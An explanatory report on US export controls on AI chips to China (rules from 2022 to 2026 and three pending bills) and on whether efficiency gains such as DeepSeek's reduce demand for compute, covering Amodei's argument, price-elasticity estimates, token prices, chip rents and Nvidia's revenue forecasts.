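# What AI companies say about future compute demand and chip export controls

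## What are the companies arguing about, and what do the export rules say?

AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies publicly disagree about whether demand for AI computing power will keep growing and whether the United States should do more to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The US government has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has spent much of that time arguing against the restrictions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued for tighter ones. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add three new sets of restrictions to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

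### Compute and the companies that supply it

"Compute" is the industry's word for the processing capacity that AI needs. *Beyond Chips*, a paper from the American Action Forum, uses the term for all the chips and infrastructure that developers use to train, deploy and improve AI systems. Most compute is in data centres, in racks of specialised chips.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by running a huge body of text or other data through thousands of chips, often for weeks, and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model whenever someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost rises with use. Companies measure and price that use in tokens, units of text that are typically a word or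 part of one.

The usual chip for both jobs is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. AI work is mainly multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU does many of those multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia releases its GPUs in named generations. Hopper dates from 2022, Blackwell from 2024, and Rubin is the one it now sells. The H100, H800, H20 and H200, which come up constantly in the export dispute, are all Hopper chips.

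Several industries contribute to each chip, starting with design. According to American Action Forum, which draws on Stanford's AI Index, Nvidia-designed chips made up 67 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, Google's 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share. AMD is Nvidia's closest American rival in selling GPUs on the open market. In a comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than Nvidia's at one common kind of arithmetic, but they think the margin is too small to draw customers away, partly because so much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

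Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Five companies dominate the production of the machines used in chip factories: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands, whose scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to the American Action Forum.

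The buyers include the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are called hyperscalers. They also include neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Both supply model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their models to others. The industry uses the term "technology stack" for all the layers involved: energy, chips, infrastructure, software, models and applications. Some companies operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models.

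Chips are scarce because developers' needs have grown faster than the chips have improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months. Their own measurements show the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips doubling every 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Over 17 months, a developer that keeps up with the trend therefore needs between 3.3 and 7.3 times as much compute. Better chips provide only a doubling, so the developer also needs roughly 1.6 to 3.6 times as many chips, which have to come from the same few factories. A shortage of either memory or processors holds up a finished system, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report shortages of both.

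This narrow supply chain also gives the United States its leverage over China. China has plenty of data, engineers and factories, but compute is one of the few things AI developers need that is scarce and that the United States and a few allies can control.

### How the rules work, and how they changed

An export control forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets the rules for AI chips. It announced the first of them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS officials gave mainly military reasons, saying that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens. The controls covered both chips and chipmaking tools, to limit what Chinese firms could make as well as what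 they could buy.

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the 2022 threshold of 4,800. The 2022 restriction applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

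So Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the A100 and H100 with slower connections and, in the H800's case, some high-precision arithmetic cut too. BIS closed this loophole a year later. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without that limit, a seller could replace one large restricted chip with several small fast ones that each pass. BIS also began requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

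Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip, for Chinese customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip exportable to China under these limits.

The Biden administration's last big move was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips many of them could buy without approval. Technology companies and foreign governments objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status.

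Policy on China itself was less stable. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence, and it also restricted AMD's comparable MI308, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In July it promised Nvidia those licences, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2025). In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. In December he allowed sales of the H200, a full-strength Hopper, and AMD's MI325X for a 25 per cent fee. BIS wrote that decision into its rules in January 2026, as JD Supra recounts. Until then officials had applied a presumption of denial, meaning that they would normally refuse a licence, but they now judge each application for chips of that class on its merits. With the H200 permitted, the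 gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured falls from 23.6 times to 3.54.

These rules covered chips that physically move. A Chinese company could still use restricted chips in someone else's data centre by renting them over the internet, which is called remote access. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that as controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold the computing power to China. Some of the chips probably also went to China illegally through diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a user or country not allowed to have it.

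BIS restricted chip rental in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the output of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). So a Chinese firm can still rent a modest cluster, but not one as large as those used to train leading models. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

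BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the agency's assertions about past deals contestable. Those assertions matter to anyone who signed such a deal in good faith.

| Date | What changed | Best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could lawfully import |
|---|---|---|
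| 7 October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | A800, later H800 |
| 17 October 2023 | Density limit; controls follow Chinese companies abroad | H20, once Nvidia had designed it |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide tiers and limits | H20 |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, in effect a ban | No H20 without a licence |
| 13 May 2025 | Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | No H20 without a licence |
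| 14 July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | H20, under licence |
| August 2025 | Government to take 15 per cent of the revenue | H20, under licence |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows the H200 for a 25 per cent fee; BIS rule follows on 15 January 2026 | H200, under licence |
| 19 November 2026 | Limits on renting large chip clusters overseas; formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule | H200, under licence, though Nvidia has stopped selling it there |

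### The three bills of 2026

BIS can do nearly all of this without asking Congress, and can undo it the same way. Three bills would take some of that freedom away. Their content, as The Business Times reported in *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, is roughly this:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips.
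- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would have officials negotiate with allies over further limits on chipmaking tools for China, and then impose US controls on foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

The wording of the OVERWATCH Act was still changing at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a version with a permanent ban, but a few days later The Business Times reported the 18-month minimum.

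Congress plans to pass all three as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, before the chip provisions were added, while the Senate's was stuck, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Pressure to add the chip bills grew in November, after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. (Huang disputes that she does.) House and Senate leaders approved the additions, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not released the final text, which both chambers still have to pass and the president has to sign.

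### Two questions, four positions

A forecast of demand for compute doesn't settle whether to keep chips from China. That also depends on whether export controls work, how fast Chinese chipmakers catch up, and how dangerous one thinks Chinese AI would be. A person who expects demand to soar can reasonably support or oppose controls, and so can a person who expects it to fade.

| | Tighten the controls | Keep or loosen the controls |
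|---|---|---|
| **Demand for compute will keep growing** | Chips will matter more each year, so a country without them falls further behind. | Controls will not hold for long, and America stays ahead by investing. Close to the view of Del Sozzo and colleagues. |
| **Demand for compute will level off** | If a strong model needs few chips, even small leaks matter; and military uses are a danger whatever the size of the market. | If a strong model needs few chips, China will get enough of them anyway, and the controls only cost American firms sales. |

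Del Sozzo and colleagues are the clearest example of an often overlooked view. They document fast growth in the need for compute, and they accept that controls make chips harder to get and more expensive in the short term, and that H200 sales could help China build leading models. But they see little evidence, in current events or in history, that the resulting gap lasts. Their example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop rivals in Europe and America from acquiring it. They don't ask for looser rules, so their place in the table is approximate.

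Both cells in the bottom row depend on the same premise, which came under active debate in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had reportedly trained on only a few thousand H800s.

Nvidia has mostly opposed export controls. Huang has long complained that they encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). On 30 November 2026, however, the company signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on chip exports to US adversaries, which The Standard called a notable shift. Huang was due before three congressional committees that week.

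The two questions are linked because a chip's value depends on forecast demand. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the B300 offers 5.16 times the H20's processing performance per dollar. On those figures, a Chinese developer limited to H20s has to spend $516 million to match what $100 million buys in America, a penalty of $416 million. If the developer's needs grow a hundredfold, the penalty grows to about $42 billion. If it can buy H200s instead, the multiple drops to 2.57 and that penalty falls to about $16 billion. The amount in dispute is therefore tens of billions of dollars for someone who expects hundredfold growth, but a few hundred million for someone who expects demand to stall. These estimates leave out electricity and assume that the chips are available.

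Nvidia, as the seller, also loses more from an export ban when China wants more compute. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect, about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). If compute decides who leads in AI, Nvidia's pitch to investors is stronger, but so is a senator's case for keeping compute away from China.

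Chip scarcity also links compute demand to export controls in the rules themselves. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter seeking an H200 licence to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to chips of the same class or better for American users. It also caps total shipments of a given chip to China at half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. Both certifications would be easy to make if chips were plentiful, but demand exceeds supply, so they can determine whether a sale happens.

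## Does more efficient AI reduce the need for chips?

For one day, Monday 27 January 2025, investors acted as though more efficient AI does reduce the need for chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its value by about $600 billion, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to have matched the best American models with far fewer chips. McKenna (2025) reported losses along the whole supply chain in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, lost over 19 per cent, TSMC more than 15 and ASML nearly 8. Constellation lost a fifth and Vistra more than a quarter; both are power companies whose shares had risen sharply on hopes of selling electricity to data centres.

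### What DeepSeek did, and what the $6 million bought

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, in December 2024. R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Most of the savings came from V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes its design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a network of many specialised parts in which each token passes through only a few. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with short 8-bit numbers and shrank the memory that the model needs to keep track of earlier text. They had the chips exchange data while calculating, which was especially useful on H800s because those chips have slowed connections.

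The famous $6 million figure comes from a table in the same report. Training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek-AI stated explicitly that this total excludes earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen, in testimony to a House committee, put the number of those experiments in the hundreds. The total also excludes the training that turned V3 into R1. McKenna nonetheless used the figure for R1 and compared it with what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched on several tests.

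The figure also excludes the cost of buying chips. The press reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, valued such a stock at around $1 billion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published within days of the crash. If the reports were right, the training run cost about half a per cent as much as the hardware.

The figure holds up for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general cost formula to V3's size and training data and got about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. The saving was also real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million hours on the better-connected H100, eleven times V3's total.

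### The first replies from Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia answered on the day of the crash. Its statement, printed in TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'*, praised R1 as an example of "test-time scaling", which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Nvidia counted this as a third way to turn computing power into better results, besides the main training run and the further training that follows it, and said that inference needs large numbers of its GPUs. Nellis (2025), in *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*, added a detail that helps Nvidia's case: DeepSeek was struggling that same Monday to cope with an influx of new users. (It had also reported a malicious attack, so popularity may not have been the only cause.)

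Jensen Huang did not comment publicly until February. He said investors were wrong to picture AI as one big training run followed by inference that needs little computing, because teaching models to reason still takes a huge amount (Fortune, 2025).

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. William Stanley Jevons was an English economist who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes Jevons on the idea that economical use means less consumption: "The very contrary is the truth." An engine that needs less coal is cheaper to run, so people find more work for engines, and the extra engines can burn more coal than the improvement saved.

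Two days later, on Microsoft's earnings call, Nadella described the DeepSeek news as "all good news", according to Dyos (2025). In a note to clients quoted by Fortune (2025), Bank of America's software analysts made the same forecast, that smarter and cheaper AI would speed up its adoption by businesses. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) called Nadella's post a happy spin, and GeekWire pointed out that the theory would presumably benefit Microsoft. Both comments are fair. Microsoft is spending heavily on data centres, so it has every reason to hope that Jevons was right about AI. The slogan and Wikipedia link in Nadella's post don't establish that the theory applies to AI.

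### Amodei's account

Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and gave an argument about demand for chips in an essay he wrote mainly to defend export controls. That argument can be judged separately from his defense of the controls.

It starts from the scaling curve, which relates what a developer spends on training to how capable the model becomes. In his made-up example, the share of important coding tasks a model solves rises by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, from 20 per cent at $1 million to 40 per cent at $10 million and 60 per cent at $100 million.

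Researchers constantly find improvements that shift this curve, and Amodei calls them compute multipliers. A 2x multiplier gives the same result for half the money, so a result of 40 per cent costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of 2x, and very occasionally finds one of 10x.

A developer with a new 2x multiplier can spend $5 million and get the 40 per cent it was going to get anyway, or spend the planned $10 million and get what $20 million used to buy, which is about 46 per cent on Amodei's example curve. Amodei thinks companies nearly always choose the better model, and usually raise the budget as well, because a more capable system is worth so much more. He argues that people expect AI to get cheaper and therefore need fewer chips because they imagine it as a single product of constant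 quality.

New kinds of training also increase demand for chips. From 2020 to 2023, developers mostly scaled up pretraining, the main training run on text. In 2024 they began adding a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Spending on that stage was still so small that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei says this explains R1, because any company with a good pretrained model could add reasoning cheaply until everyone was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the second stage too.

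He then argues that V3 was no surprise. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about 4x a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his main comparison, 9 to 12 months earlier, so at that rate an equally good model should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He also judges V3 to be about 2x worse than Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning it performed like a model trained on half the budget. With both factors combined, a model like V3 should cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times less to train than the older American models.

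Whether DeepSeek's V3 was on trend depends on what Sonnet cost, and Amodei says only "a few $10M's". On trend would mean eight times cheaper than Sonnet. V3 cost $5.6 million, so it was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, slightly behind the trend. That's why he calls DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

The weak point in Amodei's argument is his estimate that efficiency improves 4x a year. His team had estimated 1.68x in 2020, counting better algorithms alone. He raised this to 4x partly because progress had sped up and partly to include hardware and more efficient engineering. At 1.68x, a model that is a year newer and 2x worse should cost 3.4 times less, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, released about five months earlier, also suggests that it was ahead. At 4x a year, efficiency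 improves less than 2x in five months, but DeepSeek used eleven times fewer chip-hours than Meta. So DeepSeek was about on trend compared with Anthropic, whose exact costs are secret, and far ahead of it compared with Meta, whose costs are public, though this may be because Meta was inefficient.

The argument about demand depends on developers and their customers spending the savings from efficiency on more AI, however large those savings are. It can therefore hold even if DeepSeek's efficiency gains were out of the ordinary.

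### The condition under which he is right

Whether efficiency gains reduce the need for chips depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose e is the same at every price. Suppose also that efficiency improves k-fold, so that each token needs 1/k as much compute, and that the price of a token also falls to 1/k of its previous level.

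- Buyers respond to the lower price by using k^e times as many tokens.
- Each token needs 1/k as much compute.
- Total compute therefore changes by k^e × 1/k = k^(e−1).

If efficiency improves fourfold, each token takes a quarter of the compute and use grows 4^e times. If e is 1.5, use grows eightfold and total compute doubles. If e is 0.5, use only doubles and total compute halves. If e is exactly 1, total compute stays the same. Nadella and Amodei are right about chip demand if e is above 1.

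The same formula applies to training if one treats the developer as a buyer of capability. A lab with a fixed training budget has an elasticity of 1. When efficiency improves, it spends the same amount, rents the same number of chips, and gets a better model. Amodei's stronger claim, that multipliers make companies spend more, holds only if the elasticity is above 1 and investors supply the money.

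Real markets differ from this in several ways, and not all of them help the optimists.

Sellers may keep part of the saving. If compute per token falls fourfold but the price only halves, then even with e at 1.5, use grows only 2.8-fold and total compute falls by 29 per cent.

A better or cheaper model can also increase demand for compute by attracting customers who had no use for AI before. The formula leaves this out because it assumes a fixed demand curve. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this effect as workloads crossing a threshold, where it becomes worthwhile to let an AI agent work through a long job by itself once the price is low enough. If e is 0.5 and efficiency improves fourfold, new uses have to double the demand the formula predicts to keep total compute unchanged.

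Elasticity probably falls as a service gets very cheap and demand for it saturates, since a firm that already translates all its documents has none left to translate. A fourfold efficiency improvement at an elasticity of 1.5 doubles the compute needed, and another at an elasticity of 0.5 halves it, returning it to the original level.

Chip factories take years to build, so production can't rise much right away when demand jumps. The price of renting existing chips rises first.

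### What buyers do when prices fall

Most published estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The most careful are in Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* separates price from quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. It tracks how many tokens each host sold as its price changed relative to the other hosts' prices, and finds an elasticity of 1.11. A comparison that ignored differences in quality gave 0.55.

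The economists interpret the elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against the Jevons paradox, at least in the short run, because it includes customers who switch hosts when one cuts its price. Those customers add nothing to total demand, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller, and is probably below 1. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. Three of the four economists work for Microsoft or Amazon, which would probably have preferred the opposite finding.

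Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, grouped models into broader products and estimated an average elasticity of about 0.78. This estimate also includes customers who switch between products. Lisk had to assume the size of the market outside OpenRouter, which makes the estimate less reliable on the main question here, how many new customers a lower price attracts.

Other estimates deserve less weight. OpenRouter's study of its own traffic, as summarised in BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, found that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) took such data to mean that the makers of closed models can keep charging high prices, and he may well be right. But expensive models are usually better, and people buy them for that reason, so the comparison is weak evidence of what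 would happen if the same model got cheaper. At the other extreme, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 and a confirmed Jevons paradox. That figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on how the simulated buyers were designed and isn't evidence of how real buyers behave.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Total compute after a fourfold gain, if the whole market behaved this way |
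|---|---|---|
| BestHub's summary: prices and use across different models | 0.05–0.07 | Down about 73% |
| Demirer and colleagues: no control for quality | 0.55 | Down 46% |
| Lisk: groups of models | 0.78 | Down 26% |
| Demirer and colleagues: hosts of the same model | 1.11 | Up 16% |
| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*: simulation | 1.42 | Up 79% |

OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8 times and of Terra 5.6 times, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.1 times. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* also reports that most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs, so customers evidently switch between AI services very readily. These figures don't show how much more AI customers bought in total, but the increase was certainly much less than 13.8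 times.

All of these studies cover days or weeks, and the results look different over years. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. If efficiency had accounted for the entire fall and e were 0.5, the compute needed would have dropped by a factor of about 32, but nothing like that happened. In 2025, prices fell sharply at every level of quality, yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token barely changed because they kept moving to better models. On a scale that combines eight tests, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 by December.

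Amodei's argument holds for these customers, who used the savings to buy higher quality. The economists allow that a long-run Jevons effect may exist, since firms take time to decide what to do with AI. Demand may also have grown as much without the savings, as people learned what the models could do, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May while use had climbed. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). Beth Kindig, an investment analyst quoted by Asianet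 Newsable, called the falling prices and rising use an example of the Jevons paradox.

The token figures alone don't show this. After a 60 per cent fall in price, use has to reach 2.5 times its May level before buyers spend as much as they did then. Kress said use had accelerated, which could mean twice as many tokens or five times as many. Twice as many would put the elasticity below 1, and five times as many would put it well above 1.

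Rents for older chips are better evidence. If efficiency were making chips unnecessary, older ones such as Hopper should lose value first. Huang told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Blackwell was 30 to 50 times more efficient than Hopper (Patel, in *Jensen Huang*). With such a large improvement available, customers would pay more for a Hopper only if they couldn't get enough newer chips. The "up to twice" figure is the top of the range and comes from a company that sells chips, and limited supply explains part of the shortage. But rents for old hardware wouldn't keep rising for long if there were a large surplus of computing power.

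Nvidia's sales also grew after R1 appeared. Its revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024, the last full quarter before R1, according to Nvidia (2025). Two years later, quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, 3.3 times as much. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that $107.6 billion of this came from data centres, up 110 per cent in a year. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they thought DeepSeek had made chips obsolete were wrong about those two years. The figures show that greater efficiency didn't prevent the growth, but not that it caused it.

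### Why cheaper tokens may not be leaner tokens

Token prices can fall by more than the compute used per token. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and of Terra by 20 per cent (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, noted that OpenAI credited the cuts to its Sol model, which had found ways to run inference more efficiently. OpenAI quantified two gains, a 20 per cent lower cost of serving the model and over 15 per cent more efficient token generation. Even if those gains add up, they cut costs by about 30 per cent, much less than the cut in Luna's price.

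Competition probably explains some of the remaining gap, and other engineering may too. Forkast called the price cut defensive and cited a CNBC finding from that July that Chinese models accounted for 46 per cent of American businesses' token use on OpenRouter. A company that cuts its profit margin to keep customers lowers the price of a token without saving any compute. This helps chipmakers more than a price cut from greater efficiency would, because use goes up and each token needs as many chips as before.

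If a host's token price falls 60 per cent while its chip rent rises 60 per cent, it has to get four times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin (1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4). Kress's two figures cover different periods, so this is not a measurement, but it suggests that there were both large efficiency gains and large squeezes on margins.

Averages also mislead because the mix of models changes. In August 2026, Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* described prices rising for the best models while cheap models got cheaper. The amount of work done per token also varies. Willison pointed out that Google charged the same per token for two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, although it said Argon needs fewer tokens. Reasoning models tend to use more tokens because they write long chains of thought before answering. If the price per token falls by 60 per cent and a task takes five times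 as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

### Could efficiency still win?

A sceptic can accept the sales and the rents and still think that the investors of January 2025 were merely early.

Much of what people ask AI to do is easy. At the end of 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on Demirer and colleagues' scale, but nine tenths of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or below. For translation, customers used models that averaged 0.32 and paid $0.17 per million prompt tokens, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. When a small model already translates well enough, a more efficient one reduces the number of chips needed for translation, because the amount of text to translate is limited. As mid-range models improve, they will become good enough for more tasks.

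Companies may spend less on training if competitors can cheaply imitate their models. The companies Amodei describes reinvest their savings because a better model earns more money. But if a follower can produce something similar a year later at an eighth of the cost, the leader has about a year to earn back its investment. DeepSeek planned to price V3 at less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*. Amodei expected that, as spending rose, companies would soon stop being able to match each other on reasoning. But the Chinese models' 46 per cent share a year and a half later suggests that cheap competitors are still close enough to matter.

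The shortage may also be temporary. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the chip supply lasts more than two or three years. If he is right, rents that reflect scarcity in 2026 are a poor guide to conditions in 2029.

The imitation argument is the most serious of these because cheap imitators could reduce the revenue that pays for the chips. But imitators need chips too. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, said the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipping advanced chips. If low prices move work from an expensive American model to a cheap Chinese one, the developers' profits fall more than the demand for compute does.

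Through 2025, buyers passed up the savings on easy tasks and moved to better models faster than demand for those tasks saturated, though saturation is a real possibility for particular tasks. When OpenAI announced its price cuts, it still said it needed both more compute and more productive compute. In November 2026, Nvidia's Kress described demand as "far exceeding supply" (NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*). Both companies have an interest in saying demand is high, but customers who have no such interest are also renewing Hopper rentals at higher rates.

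Amodei has therefore been right so far that demand for chips would rise, though the short-run elasticities suggest that cheaper tokens alone would not have raised it. Better models and new uses were also needed. If those stopped arriving, further efficiency gains would probably start to reduce the number of chips the world needs, and rental prices for old Hopper chips would be among the first to fall.

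## Will demand for compute keep growing as the companies forecast?

Demand for compute has so far grown about as fast as the companies forecast in late 2025, and in some cases much faster. It will probably keep growing through 2027. After that, the forecasts depend on revenue that AI companies have yet to earn and on borrowing that became harder in the autumn of 2026.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "demand", which can mean that people want to use AI, that someone can pay for it, that companies have ordered chips, or that there is electricity to run those chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, mentioned three of these in November 2026 when she said the company's latest forecast took account of data-centre readiness, customers' demand and their access to capital, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Gains After-Hours*. Any one of them can fall short even if the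 others don't. A developer with millions of users may be unable to borrow money, for example, or a cloud company that has money and chips may lack a data centre with enough power to run them.

### The forecasts so far

In November 2025 Nvidia told investors it foresaw $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months. It also expected the whole industry to spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

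The $500 billion forecast was roughly right. Nvidia took in $361.7 billion over the next four quarters and expects about $130 billion more by the end of January 2027. Of that $492 billion total, perhaps $450 billion comes from data centres. If the forecast also covered chips Nvidia had sold earlier in 2025, the company will easily exceed it, because its revenue from February 2025 to January 2027 should be about $640 billion.

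Nvidia's quarterly forecasts have been too low. It predicted revenue of $65 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026 and made $68.1 billion, then predicted $108 billion for the quarter that ended in October and made $115.8 billion. Companies like to set targets they can beat, so these results are weaker evidence than they look. Nvidia took a bigger risk in August 2026, when it forecast 70 per cent growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. It has since raised that to 75 per cent, which works out at about $740 billion. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth closer to double, but that Nvidia couldn't get enough supplies to deliver it (Gulf News' *Strong AI chip demand fuels Nvidia's Q2 results*).

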